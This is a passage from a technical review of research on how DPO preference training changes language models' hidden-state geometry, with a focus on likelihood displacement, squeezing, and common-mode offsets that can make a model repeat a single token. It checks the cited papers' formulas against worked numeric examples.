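They report that $\alpha$ is higher in the last layers of aligned models and interpret this as concentration, but the formula implies the opposite. A larger $\alpha$ makes the exponent $1/\alpha$ smaller, so the singular values decay more slowly and more directions stay in use.

Suppose 64 singular values follow the power law exactly. The paper's measure of effective dimension is $1/\sum_k p_k^2$, where $p_k$ is the share of the variance in direction $k$. This gives 2.5 dimensions for $\alpha=1$ and 13.8 for $\alpha=2$.

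The abstract defines $\alpha$ differently, as the slope of the log-log plot with its sign reversed, so a larger $\alpha$ would mean faster decay. An appendix uses the first definition again and states that $\alpha$ increases when the tail decays more slowly. If the published numbers come from the formula in the method section, SPINAL's results agree with the rise in rank that Li and colleagues measured, but if they come from the one in the abstract, the results conflict.

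The paper's contraction score combines $\alpha$ with a second quantity, which measures how much the model's prediction changes from one layer to the next. Das and colleagues apply the unembedding to the hidden states of intermediate layers, a technique called the logit lens, to get a next-token distribution $p_\ell$ at every layer $\ell$. The distance between the predictions of two neighbouring layers is

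$$D_\ell=\frac{2}{\pi}\arccos\sum_v\sqrt{p_\ell(v)\,p_{\ell+1}(v)}$$

averaged over prompts. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they share no tokens. For example, a change from 50:50 to 90:10 between two tokens gives a distance of 0.30. For a model with $L$ layers, the contraction score is

$$\Delta_{\text{align}}=\sum_{\ell=L-9}^{L}\Big[\big(\alpha_\ell^{\text{aligned}}-\alpha_\ell^{\text{base}}\big)-\big(D_\ell^{\text{aligned}}-D_\ell^{\text{base}}\big)\Big]$$

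The score rises if $\alpha$ goes up or the predictions change less from layer to layer. The overall SPINAL score is a weighted sum of three terms: this score, a measure of how smoothly the last layers change, and their share of the training gradient.

| Aligned model | Contraction score | Gradient share of the last ten layers | Reported SPINAL score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 0.184 | 64% | 0.779 |
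| Gemma 3 | 0.152 | 61% | 0.731 |
| Llama 3 | 0.134 | 59% | 0.705 |
| DeepSeek | 0.126 | 58% | 0.681 |
| Qwen | 0.119 | 56% | 0.665 |

All five contraction scores are positive, but we can't tell from them how much the spectrum changed. Phi-2's 0.184 is a total over ten layers, and in principle all of it could come from smaller distances between predictions. Those distances don't measure rank, since a model whose next-to-last layer already predicts the right word can have hidden states that vary in every dimension.

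The SPINAL scores in the table also don't match the stated formula. It weights the contraction score by 0.4, smoothness by 0.2 and the gradient share by 0.3, and neither smoothness nor the gradient share can exceed 1. Phi-2's score could therefore be at most 0.574, but the table lists 0.779. An appendix defines both the contraction score and the weights differently, which may account for some of the mismatch.

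Even an accurate measurement of these models would not isolate the effect of DPO. The paper lists pretrained models with their publicly released chat versions, such as Llama 3 8B with Llama 3 8B Instruct, so a difference between the two could also come from SFT or any other step the developers took.

In Das and colleagues' tests on Phi-2, the contraction score fell from 0.184 to 0.077 when they spread fine-tuning evenly over all layers, and to 0.063 when they used reward modelling instead of DPO. The second result is interesting because a reward model with a linear head should be more exposed to a loss of dimensions than a DPO policy, but it is hard to interpret because the sign of the score's main component is in doubt. In a third variant, random weights in the last layers reduced the score to 0.051, which shows only that the score depends on those layers.

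Studies disagree about where preference training acts. *Alignment may be localized*, which summarizes a causal study of at least one language model, places the effect in a few circuits in the middle layers. This finding can be compatible with a change in the spectrum at other layers. Training might change a decision in the middle of the network, which later layers could then turn into larger differences in the hidden states.

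### Weights with nearly unchanged spectra

If DPO made the weight matrices low-rank, the hidden states would probably lose dimensions too. In *GRRR*, Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026) looked for changes in the weights of models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They analysed seven weight matrices in every layer for 29 training steps from 12 series of checkpoints, including SFT, DPO and several kinds of reinforcement learning.

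Their method starts from the singular value decomposition of a matrix before training, $W_0=U_0\Sigma_0V_0^\top$. Each singular value is the strength with which the matrix turns one input direction into one output direction. Writing the change in the same coordinates gives

$$P=U_0^\top(W_1-W_0)V_0$$

where $W_1$ is the matrix after training. The diagonal entries of $P$ make existing connections stronger or weaker. The off-diagonal entries send an input direction to additional outputs. If the matrix isn't square, part of the change can also lie outside these coordinates, in directions that the original matrix did not read from or write to.

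For small changes to a matrix, only changes to the diagonal entries have much effect on the singular values. Suppose a matrix multiplies one direction by 3 and another by 1. Adding 0.1 to the first diagonal entry raises the larger singular value to 3.1. Adding 0.1 to an off-diagonal entry instead changes the singular values only to 3.002 and 0.999, even though the second input now also affects the first output.

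In every step, the singular values before and after training had a cosine similarity above 0.9999. This rules out a large change in the strong directions, but weak ones could still have been lost. If a matrix had singular values of 100 and 1 and the second dropped to zero, the similarity would still be 0.99995. Real matrices have thousands of singular values and usually a less extreme spectrum, but the similarity is still a poor test for weak directions.

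Qi and colleagues also tested which part of the change mattered for performance by removing the diagonal part from the trained models and measuring accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks. In 24 of the 25 steps that had improved average accuracy by at least one point, the model without the diagonal part stayed within 4.3 points of the full model.

The exception, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on outputs of the much larger DeepSeek-R1, lost 20.3 points. Without the diagonal part, it kept reconsidering its answers, writing "Wait" an average of 172 times per answer, up from 46. The test is less informative about DPO, because one of the DPO steps, in the Zephyr series, improved the mathematics score too little to be among the 25, and mathematics is not the main purpose of most preference training.

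### Why hidden states can still lose dimensions

The spread of a layer's outputs depends on how its weights align with its inputs. If the inputs have covariance $C$ and the layer multiplies them by $W$, the outputs have covariance $WCW^\top$, whose eigenvalues can't be determined from the singular values of $W$ alone.

Suppose the inputs have a variance of 1 along one axis and 9 along another, and the layer multiplies the first axis by 3 and the second by 1. Variance scales with the square of the multiplier, so both outputs have a variance of 9 and their effective rank is 2. If training swaps the two multipliers, the layer's singular values are still 3 and 1, but the output variances become 1 and 81, and the effective rank of the outputs falls to 1.07.

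A complete swap is far more drastic than a typical post-training update, but small changes in alignment could add up over a language model's dozens of layers. They could also raise the rank, as the same example shows in reverse. The nonlinear parts of the network could change the rank too, since a small shift in the inputs can switch units on or off for many prompts at once. The unchanged weight spectra therefore make one route to collapse unlikely but don't rule out others.

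### Sparse updates

*On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why DPO changes so few weights. It uses the neural tangent kernel, an approximation that treats the network's output as a linear function of small changes to its parameters $\theta$. Each preference pair then has a fixed feature vector:

$$\phi=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$$

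Under this approximation, DPO becomes logistic regression on these vectors. If every pair can be ranked correctly, the direction of the update converges to the one that maximizes the margin on the hardest pairs.

This makes the update sparse in both the data and the parameters. It is sparse in the data because only the hardest pairs, known as support vectors, determine the final direction. If two pairs have DPO score differences of 2 and 10, the loss weights the first about 2,600 times as heavily. The update is sparse in the parameters because the gradients of the chosen and rejected responses tend to cancel where the responses share tokens. For "The capital is Paris" and "The capital is Lyon", the contributions of the first three words are identical and cancel exactly. Words shared after the responses diverge cancel only in part, because their contexts differ.

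However, sparsity and low rank are different properties. An update to a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix that changes only the diagonal affects 0.1 percent of the entries but can have full rank, while adding the same number to every entry is an update of rank one. The sparsity result therefore doesn't show whether the effective rank of the hidden states will rise or fall.

The approximation also can't predict whether the representations will collapse, because it holds the feature vectors fixed at their initial values. That is reasonable only if training barely changes the network's internal representations. The convergence to the hardest pairs may matter little in practice, since it is very slow and DPO runs usually make only a few passes over the data.

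### Subspaces that move or stay

In *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied the internal activity behind two failures, endless repetition and sycophancy (agreeing with a user regardless of the facts), in 23 models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families. For each model and behaviour, they selected the feed-forward units that best predicted the behaviour and used a low-dimensional subspace to describe those units' main patterns of activity. They then tracked the subspaces through further training.

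To compare two subspaces of dimension $r$, they used the overlap

$$S=\frac{1}{r}\,\lVert U_a^\top U_b\rVert_F^2$$

where the columns of $U_a$ and $U_b$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the two subspaces. The overlap is 1 if the subspaces are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. Two lines at an angle of 60 degrees have an overlap of 0.25.

SFT moved the subspaces substantially, which Wang and colleagues call rewriting. Reward optimization mostly kept the subspaces in place and produced what they call reweighting, a change in how often the model entered the states associated with a behaviour or how strongly those states affected the output.

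Effective rank can fall even when a subspace stays in place. Suppose the activity varies equally along two axes before training, and training reduces the variance along the second to a hundredth of its original value. The two axes still span the same plane, so the overlap is 1, but the effective rank has fallen from 2 to about 1.06. SFT could also rotate a subspace without changing its effective rank. The finding is therefore compatible with either a rise or a fall in effective rank under both SFT and DPO.

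### Neurons that point in similar directions

*Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization* (2025), which introduced a method called RoPO, attributes failures of DPO to a collapse in the weights. It argues that DPO lowers the probabilities of rejected responses too much and that the weight vectors of individual neurons become too similar. According to the paper, the resulting redundancy causes long, repetitive answers and the loss of earlier knowledge.

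Hyperspherical energy measures this kind of similarity. It scales every neuron $w_i$ to length one, giving $\hat w_i$, and adds up the inverse distances:

$$E=\sum_{i\neq j}\frac{1}{\lVert\hat w_i-\hat w_j\rVert}$$

Two neurons contribute 0.71 each time the sum counts the pair if they are at a right angle, and 5.7 if they are 10 degrees apart. A layer whose neurons point in similar directions therefore has a high energy.

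RoPO limits training to updates based on rotations. Applying the same rotation to all neurons in a layer preserves the angles between them and the energy. The model can still learn because the neurons respond to different inputs after the rotation. The paper reports better results than DPO on the chat benchmarks AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench.

RoPO's better results don't establish that neuron collapse was the problem. Its rotations also limit how far the model can move from its starting point, and it trains only a tiny fraction of the parameters. Either restriction might prevent the same failures. Isolating the cause would require comparing RoPO with a method that has both restrictions to the same degree but lets the angles between neurons change.

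The GRRR results are also hard to reconcile with a strong collapse of this kind. Two neurons of length one at right angles form a matrix with singular values 1 and 1. If the angle shrinks to 10 degrees, the singular values become 1.41 and 0.12, and the cosine similarity between the old and new values is only 0.77. If most neurons in a layer did this, the similarity could hardly stay above 0.9999. The similarity measure could miss a collapse among a few neurons, though, and Qi and colleagues may not have studied the models in which DPO fails worst.

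### Whether the findings conflict

Part of the apparent disagreement could come from the choice of inputs. Suppose training triples the spread of the hidden states along one axis, which separates requests the model should refuse from those it should answer. The hidden states might vary as much along this axis as along the others for chat prompts, but very little for web pages.

| Inputs | Eigenvalues before | Effective rank before | Eigenvalues after | Effective rank after |
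|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat prompts | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 9, 1, 1, 1 | 2.3 |
| Web pages | 0.11, 1, 1, 1 | 3.4 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 |

The same change to the model lowers the rank on one set of inputs and raises it on the other. Das and colleagues took their prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, so their results could plausibly differ from those of Li and colleagues in this way. The example also shows that rank can rise on web text while falling on the kinds of prompts people give a chat model.

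The token's position in the text could also matter. SPINAL's detailed protocol uses the last token of the prompt, whereas a passage of web text may end anywhere. At the end of the prompt, the last layer's hidden state directly determines only the first token of the response. DPO trains the model on every token of the response, so hidden states later in an answer could lose or gain dimensions without the change showing up at the prompt.

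The choice of layer explains less of the difference between the results. Li and colleagues measured the last layer during post-training, which is also one of the ten layers measured in SPINAL. Li and colleagues found the same phases in intermediate layers during pretraining, but DPO may not affect all layers alike.

The two measures respond to different parts of the spectrum. RankMe is most sensitive to the directions with the most variance. SPINAL's fit leaves out the largest singular values, so if DPO doubled the largest one and changed nothing else, RankMe would fall and $\alpha$ would stay the same. The sample sizes also differ greatly. A batch of 64 prompts can reveal at most 63 dimensions once the mean is removed, whereas Li and colleagues say their measures need about 10,000 samples. Those 63 dimensions are a small part of a hidden state with thousands of entries, so a change in weak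 directions could easily be missed.

Differences between the models and their training could account for the rest. Li and colleagues observed DPO as a separate stage, while SPINAL's pairs of public checkpoints combine several stages.

But because $\alpha$ is uncertain, there may be no conflict for these explanations to resolve. Das and colleagues could check this with their existing data by reporting the effective rank alongside $\alpha$. For DPO itself, the most useful measurement would compare an SFT model before and after DPO, on both web text and preference prompts and at several positions in the responses. It would also report the eigenvalues as well as the effective rank.

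## Why can the preferred response become less likely?

The DPO loss depends only on the margin between the chosen and rejected responses, so it can improve while the chosen response becomes less likely, provided the rejected response's log-probability falls by more. This is called likelihood displacement. Whether it happens depends on how updates to the shared weights affect each response, which depends partly on the hidden states. Displacement is therefore related to the geometry of the representations, but it can happen without any loss of dimensions.

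### A case with four tokens

Suppose a model answers a prompt with one token, which it predicts from a hidden state $h$. The unembedding rows are (2, 0) for "No", (2, −1) for "Never", (1, 0) for "Maybe" and (−1, 3) for "Yes". In the preference pair, "No" is chosen and "Never" is rejected. DPO then moves $h$ along the difference between their rows, which is (0, 1). The table shows this movement with a fixed unembedding and $\beta=0.1$.

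| Hidden state | No (chosen) | Never (rejected) | Maybe | Yes | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 41% | 41% | 15% | 2% | 0.693 |
| (1, 0.5) | 46% | 28% | 17% | 10% | 0.668 |
| (1, 1) | 37% | 13% | 13% | 37% | 0.644 |
| (1, 2) | 5% | 0.6% | 2% | 93% | 0.598 |

Between the first and last rows, the log-probability of "No" falls from −0.88 to −3.07 and that of "Never" from −0.88 to −5.07. The margin has grown by 2, so the loss is lower, but the model now almost always answers "Yes". Subtracting one answer's row from the other's removed what "No" and "Never" have in common, which is what distinguished them from "Yes".

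In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this. When a model is trained on one pair of single-token answers, the other tokens whose likelihood rises most are those whose unembedding rows align best with the chosen token's row minus the rejected token's row. They also prove that the chosen token can't become less likely in this setting if the hidden state is fixed and training updates only the unembedding.

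They then ran the experiment on real models, briefly fine-tuning each one on one-word answers before training it with DPO on a single prompt that asked whether it agreed with a statement. When "No" was preferred over "Never", the probability of "No" in OLMo-1B fell from 0.85 to 0.01 in the largest drop, while "Yes" and some other tokens became more likely. When "Sure" was preferred over "Yes" in Llama-3-8B, training shifted probability to "Maybe", "No" and "Never".

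Razin and colleagues call such shifts catastrophic, and call displacement benign when the probability goes to equally good answers. In the OLMo-1B case, displacement was catastrophic at first and then mostly benign. "Yes" had gained 0.40 on average after five training steps, but by step 25 the largest gain was 0.90, for "no" with a leading space. A fall in the chosen response's probability is therefore weak evidence of harm unless we know which responses gained.

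### When a gradient step lowers both responses

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, give a condition that covers responses of any length. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities with respect to all the model's weights. A small DPO step changes the log-probabilities by

$$\Delta\log\pi(y_w)\approx C\big(\|g_w\|^2-g_w\cdot g_l\big),\qquad \Delta\log\pi(y_l)\approx C\big(g_w\cdot g_l-\|g_l\|^2\big)$$

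where $C$ is positive. With $g_w=(1,0)$ and $g_l=(2,1)$, the chosen response changes by $-C$ and the rejected one by $-3C$, so both fall while the margin grows by $2C$. Yuan and colleagues call this coupling gradient entanglement. The chosen response can fall only if the rejected gradient is the longer of the two. If the chosen gradient is longer, both responses can rise instead, which is a problem when the aim is to suppress an unsafe answer.

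Shared words can make the dot product large. Yuan and colleagues analyse two responses that differ in one word in the middle, assuming that the model gives the shared ending a higher probability after the chosen word than after the rejected one. In their simplified model, a DPO step makes the chosen word more likely but every shared word after it less likely. Suppose the two differing words start out equally likely, and each later word has only one alternative and a probability of 0.9 in the chosen response and 0.7 in the rejected one. In units of the step size, the log-probability of the chosen word then rises by 1 and that of each later word falls by 0.04, so 25 later words cancel the gain.

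Results from a test with the small model GPT-2 were consistent with this analysis. When the answers were just "Positive" and "Negative", the chosen answer became more likely. When both answers ended in "sentiment", the chosen answer's probability fell, and it fell further when both ended in "sentiment based on my judgement".

Yuan and colleagues' proof for single tokens assumes frozen hidden states, a condition under which Razin and colleagues also rule out displacement. When hidden states are trainable, the result depends on the model's unembedding. This could explain why GPT-2 behaved differently from the models in Razin and colleagues' experiments, where one-word answers were enough to cause displacement.

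Adding a term to the loss that directly rewards the chosen response makes the condition easier to satisfy. When Yuan and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on a summarization dataset, plain DPO lowered the log-probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses, whereas four methods with such a term raised the log-probability of the chosen response.

### Measuring similarity with CHES

Computing full gradients for every pair is expensive, so Razin and colleagues derived a cheaper score from the hidden states. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the last-layer hidden states from which the model predicts the tokens of the chosen response, and $H_l$ the same sum for the rejected response. The centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, is

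$$\text{CHES}=H_w\cdot H_l-\|H_w\|^2$$

A higher score predicts more displacement. The formula resembles the entanglement condition because the unembedding's contribution to $g_w\cdot g_l$ is a weighted sum of dot products between hidden states. Setting all the weights to one gives $H_w\cdot H_l$, and the same simplification turns $\|g_w\|^2$ into $\|H_w\|^2$. The simplification is rough, since only about 69 percent of the actual weights are positive.

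Suppose, in two dimensions, that the chosen response has two tokens with hidden states (1, 0) and (1, 1), so $H_w=(2,1)$ and $\|H_w\|^2=5$. The first state depends only on the prompt, so every response shares it.

| Hidden states of the rejected response | $H_l$ | CHES | Length-normalized CHES |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), (2, 1) | (3, 1) | 2 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0), (−1, 1) | (0, 1) | −4 | −1 |
| (1, 0), (1, 1), (1, 1) | (3, 2) | 3 | 0.08 |

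The third response gets the highest CHES mainly because it is longer. The normalized version corrects for this by replacing the sums with averages.

To test the CHES score, Razin and colleagues used it to rank the pairs in UltraFeedback and picked five subsets of 512 pairs, ranging from the lowest scores to the highest. They trained models on each subset separately. The higher the subset's scores, the more the probability of the chosen responses fell, and in the lowest-scoring subset it rose. Neither the number of edits between the two responses nor the dot product of their final hidden states predicted displacement.

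Length may explain part of this success. In pairs with high CHES, the rejected response was often longer than the chosen one. Longer responses tend to have larger gradients, which makes displacement more likely under the entanglement condition. Ranking pairs by length difference alone would have been a useful comparison.

### Refusal training that reduced refusals

Displacement can defeat the purpose of training. Razin and colleagues tried to make two chat models refuse unsafe requests more often, though both already refused most of them. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests. Refusals were preferred over compliance, and a reward model chose between the responses when both refused or both complied. In more than 70 percent of the pairs, both responses were refusals.

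As with "No" and "Never", using DPO to train the models to prefer one refusal over another made them less likely to refuse. The refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5 to 54.8 percent for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4 to 33.4 percent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It fell by similar amounts on test prompts.

Training on only the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest length-normalized CHES prevented the drop. It also raised refusal rates more than adding an SFT term to the loss did. Keeping up to 15 percent of the pairs worked about as well, but refusal rates fell with larger shares.

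Five percent of about 370 training prompts is fewer than 20 pairs, so the smaller amount of training could account for some of the protection. None of the reported comparisons used a random subset of the same size. A simpler filter that keeps only pairs with one refusal and one compliant answer might also work, since those pairs tended to have low scores. Displacement did not occur when Razin and colleagues trained on a separate dataset of only such pairs.

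### Draining the chosen response in a bag-of-words model

*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) shows that displacement can occur even in a model without hidden states. The paper uses a bag-of-words model, which gives each word one adjustable score and ignores word order. DPO raises the scores of words that appear more often in the chosen response and lowers the scores of words that appear more often in the rejected one.

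If a vocabulary has five equally likely words, every four-word text starts with a probability of 0.0016, including the chosen sentence "the film is good" and the rejected sentence "the film is bad". If training raises the score of "good" by 3 and lowers that of "bad" by 3, the probability of the chosen sentence falls to 0.00007 and that of the rejected one to 0.0000002, while the probability of "good good good good" rises to 0.57. The chosen sentence becomes less likely because raising the score of "good" takes probability away from "the", "film" and "is", which the sentence also contains.

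The proof shows that an upper limit on the chosen response's probability never rises during training, and falls when the two responses differ in the counts of more than one word. The probability itself can rise at first, as in the four-token case. A real language model takes context into account and needn't repeat "good", so the result shows that the loss permits the chosen response to become less likely, but not that this usually happens with DPO.

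Fisch and colleagues also examine a model with a separate parameter for every response. If no chosen response also appears as a rejected one, the loss reaches its minimum once all rejected responses have zero probability and the chosen ones have any probability above zero. Changing $\beta$ affects how fast training reaches these solutions but doesn't remove them.

### Unlikely rejected responses

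Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, attribute displacement to pushing down a response that was already unlikely. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 70, 20, 9 and 1 percent, and a gradient step of size 1 pushes down the last one. Because of the softmax, the step also raises the other tokens' logits in proportion to their probabilities. The new probabilities are about 80, 14, 6 and 0.2 percent. The rejected token loses less than one percentage point, but the top token gains ten, mostly from the two middle tokens. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect.

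DPO also pushes the chosen response up, which partly offsets the squeeze. At the first token where the two responses differ, the preceding text is identical, so the squeeze cancels exactly in the gradient on the logits. At later tokens the contexts differ, so the cancellation is incomplete. Squeezing under DPO therefore depends on the responses continuing past that first difference, unlike in the four-token case.

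In experiments with Pythia and Qwen1.5 models, the researchers tracked many kinds of response during DPO, including rephrasings of the chosen and rejected ones, and all of them became less likely. They also added up the log-probabilities of the model's top token at each position of the chosen response, and this total rose from −113 to −63. The model's predictions therefore became more concentrated, but no particular answer necessarily became more likely, because the top token can change during training.

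If unlikely rejected responses cause the problem, making them more likely before DPO should help. Ren and Sutherland did this by including the rejected responses in SFT. After four epochs of DPO, the resulting model's answers beat those of the ordinary pipeline in 69 percent of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60 percent of those judged by Claude.

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024) reach a similar recommendation in *3D-Properties*. The three properties are a drastic drop in the probability of rejected responses, a degradation of training into only suppressing those responses, and a dispersion of probability to unseen responses. They argue that the gradient with respect to the rejected response's probability grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. When the chosen response has a probability of 0.1 and the rejected one 0.001, the gradient for the rejected response is 100 times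 as large. But DPO's gradients with respect to the two log-probabilities are equal in size, and they acknowledge in an appendix that the gradients for individual tokens have the same scale, so the ratio doesn't explain displacement by itself.

Yan and colleagues first trained a small network with four prompts and ten possible responses. The chosen responses gained probability, then lost it to two responses that never appeared in the training pairs. The effect was mild when both chosen and rejected responses started out likely. The researchers then trained two Baichuan2 models on mathematics problems, using responses from different sources. The table gives the percentage of answers that GPT-4 rated fully correct.

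| Source of chosen responses | Source of rejected responses | 13B model | 33B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | No DPO | 32.2 | 44.5 |
| Baichuan2-33B | Baichuan2-33B | 37.1 | 47.5 |
| Dataset solutions | Baichuan2-33B | 32.9 | 44.2 |
| Baichuan2-33B | Qwen, a weaker model | 28.3 | 44.5 |
| Dataset solutions | Qwen, a weaker model | 26.8 | 46.6 |

Likely responses worked best for both models, but for the 33B model the least likely combination came second. The sources also differ in quality, so these scores don't isolate the effect of likelihood.

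Displacement can still be severe when the training responses come from the model itself, as in Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment. The model already gives these responses high probability, which should reduce squeezing, but they can also be very similar to each other, which increases entanglement.

### Where the lost probability goes

The accounts agree that the loss leaves the absolute probabilities open, but they make different predictions about which responses gain.

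| Account | When the chosen response falls | What gains probability |
|---|---|---|
| Unembedding and CHES | The responses have similar representations | For single tokens, those aligned with the chosen-minus-rejected direction |
| Gradient entanglement | The gradients overlap and the rejected one is longer | No specific prediction |
| Squeezing | The rejected response is already unlikely | The model's most likely tokens |
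| Bag of words | The responses share many words | Repetitions of the word that best separates them |
| 3D-Properties | The rejected probability approaches zero | Unseen responses in general |

The last prediction is hard to test in Yan and colleagues' small network because it had only two unseen responses, too few to tell whether probability spreads broadly or concentrates on one response.

Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, support the squeezing explanation with a theorem that when the chosen response becomes less likely, the probability it loses goes mainly to the model's most likely output. The theorem can't hold in general. In the four-token case, a small further step from (1, 0.5) lowers the probabilities of both "No" and "Maybe" but raises that of "Yes", which is less likely than either.

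They trained a small Qwen model on five correct and five incorrect responses to the question "11 × 12 = ?", leaving out the model's most likely response. That response still became more likely, as did the correct ones. So DPO can strengthen a response outside the data even without displacement.

*Rethinking DPO* (2025) argues that if the chosen and rejected responses both become less likely, the lost probability must go to responses outside the data, and reports such a shift in experiments. The argument holds because the probabilities of all responses to a prompt add up to one. But the data contains only two responses per prompt, so even a good paraphrase of the chosen response counts as outside it.

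Long responses also have very little probability to lose. In Ren and Sutherland's runs, the average chosen response had a log-probability of about −130 before fine-tuning, which is a probability of less than $10^{-56}$. Even if that fell to zero, almost no probability would move to other responses. Users notice changes in whole families of responses, such as all refusals, so researchers need to measure those families directly.

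### The comparison with hard negatives

Similar chosen and rejected responses resemble hard negatives in contrastive learning, which are the wrong matches closest to the correct one. In both cases, it is difficult to push the wrong option away without also disturbing the right one. But an image network's softmax covers only the items in a batch, whereas a language model divides its probability among all possible responses. Training on a pair of responses can therefore raise the probability of an answer outside that pair, such as "Yes".

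Squeezing fits the analogy even less well. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process both images and text, finds that squeezing occurs when the rejected response is an easy negative, one to which the model already assigns low probability. Squeezing is only one cause of likelihood displacement, although *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* treats the two as the same effect.

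None of these mechanisms requires a loss of rank. A common-mode offset, for example, could move probability from "No" to "Yes" without changing the centred spectrum. The bag-of-words model has no hidden states to collapse.

The timing is also evidence against collapse as the explanation. Razin and colleagues computed CHES before DPO, so the similarity that predicted displacement can't be a result of the preference training. A high CHES score also doesn't mean that the model uses few dimensions, because it compares only two responses to one prompt.

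Collapse could still make displacement worse. If all hidden states were identical, the length-normalized CHES would be zero for every pair, so pairs with clearly negative scores would lose their protection against displacement. Measuring CHES and effective rank throughout the same DPO run would show whether anything like this happens in practice.

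## Can all hidden states shift together unnoticed by the loss?

All of a language model's final hidden states can shift by nearly the same vector during preference training. The loss barely changes, because the shift affects the scores of chosen and rejected responses almost equally. In *ECHO*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues show that such a shift can grow until the model repeats a single token. This happened mostly under a loss that keeps pushing for far larger margins than ordinary DPO does. The shift moves the mean of the hidden states and doesn't by itself remove any dimensions.

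### How a shared shift escapes the loss

Let $h_t$ be the trained model's final hidden state at position $t$ of a response, and $h_t^{\text{base}}$ the base model's state at the same position in the same text. Li and colleagues split the difference into two parts:

$$h_t-h_t^{\text{base}}=\bar b+r_t$$

The common-mode offset $\bar b$ is the average difference over all positions in a set of rejected responses, usually 80. The residual $r_t$ is the difference at position $t$ minus $\bar b$.

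Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens with unembedding rows (1, −1) for A, (−1, 1) for B and (1, 1) for C. At some position, the chosen response continues with A from the hidden state (2, −2), and the rejected response continues with B from (−2, 2). The model gives each token a probability of 98 percent in its own response. If training adds (5, 5) to both states, the logits of A and B stay the same but the logit of C rises by 10. The model now gives C a probability of 99.8 percent in both responses. The log-probabilities of A and B both fall by 6.0, so the margin between the responses doesn't change.

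The two changes cancel exactly only because the example is symmetric. If the model had been less sure of B, with a hidden state of (−1, 1), the log-probability of B would have fallen by 7.9. The margin would have grown by 1.9, so the shift would have slightly lowered the loss.

Li and colleagues prove that, for small shifts, the loss depends only on the shift's component along one direction, which is a weighted average of the differences between the chosen and rejected responses' score gradients. A hidden state has thousands of dimensions, so nearly all possible small shifts barely change the loss.

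That doesn't explain why an offset grows in the first place. One likely reason is that lifting an unrelated token lowers a rejected response's score at every position at once. The chosen response falls too, as in likelihood displacement, but the residual can offset part of its fall. In the main experiment, the offset alone would have lowered the chosen score by 65 nats per token, whereas training actually lowered it by 21. (A nat is one unit of natural logarithm, so a fall of one nat divides a probability by about 2.7.)

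Fine-tuning without a ranking loss also creates an offset. Llama-2-7B trained only to make the chosen responses more likely developed an offset of length 56, but this offset raised no token's logit by more than 3.4. The ranking loss therefore seems to affect mainly the offset's direction and length.

### Good rankings and broken text

Most of the experiments use a per-token ranking loss. It scores a response by its average log-probability per token, without a reference model:

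$$s(y)=\frac{1}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x),\qquad \mathcal L=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,s(y_w)-\beta\,s(y_l)\big)$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response. For a ranked list of four responses, the loss is the sum of three softmax terms, one each for picking the best of all four, the best of the remaining three and the better of the last two.

Li and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on 5,383 such lists about driving decisions, ranked by how severe the physical consequences would be. They used adapters, which are small trainable matrices added to frozen weights. After 504 steps, or three passes over the data, the model ranked the best response first in 99.5 percent of 600 unseen lists. But 96 percent of the text samples it generated were degenerate, and almost all of these repeated the fragment "textt". This token had gained 89 percent of the probability that other tokens lost relative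 to the base model. The researchers call such a dominant token a vocabulary well.

Training all the weights instead of adapters led to the same token. The researchers had predicted from two earlier runs that this collapse would occur between steps 200 and 300, and it occurred at step 250.

They repeated the adapter experiment on 17 base-model lineages with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and 14 collapsed. Six did so within the original training budget and the other eight in runs three or six times as long. Twelve of the 14 formed a single-token well, while Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-2-9B mostly cycled through forms of "collision" or "crash". Of the three that did not collapse, Llama-3.2-3B remained fairly fluent at six times the original budget. Phi-3-mini and Gemma-2-2B were trained for at most three times the budget, so they might have collapsed with longer training.

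A run counted as collapsed if one token took most of the released probability or if most samples were degenerate. Fourteen of the 17 lineages collapsed by this definition, but in three of those 14, fewer than a quarter of the samples repeated themselves. This repetition rate can understate the damage, because some wells appear only after the visible answer ends and others keep changing their surface form.

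To measure the offset's effect on the scores, the researchers added it to the base model's hidden states on 200 unseen lists. The table shows the results in nats per token for four collapsed runs.

| Model and data | Change in chosen score | Change in rejected score | Average size of the change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, driving lists | −65.1 | −65.2 | 0.2 |
| Llama-2-7B, UltraFeedback | −14.5 | −15.2 | 1.4 |
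| Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback | −29.2 | −30.1 | 1.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, UltraFeedback | −26.0 | −27.1 | 2.7 |

The last column can exceed the difference between the other two because the margin rose on some lists and fell on others. Even the smallest drop in log-probability, about 15 nats, makes an average token three million times less likely. Random vectors of the same length changed the scores by only 0.3 to 2.2 nats, so the direction of the offset matters as well as its size.

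The shift is common to different texts. In each of six runs, the offsets of individual rejected responses had a median cosine similarity above 0.97 with their mean. The cosine similarity between the chosen and rejected offsets ranged from 0.83 to 0.996.

### Four tests of the cause

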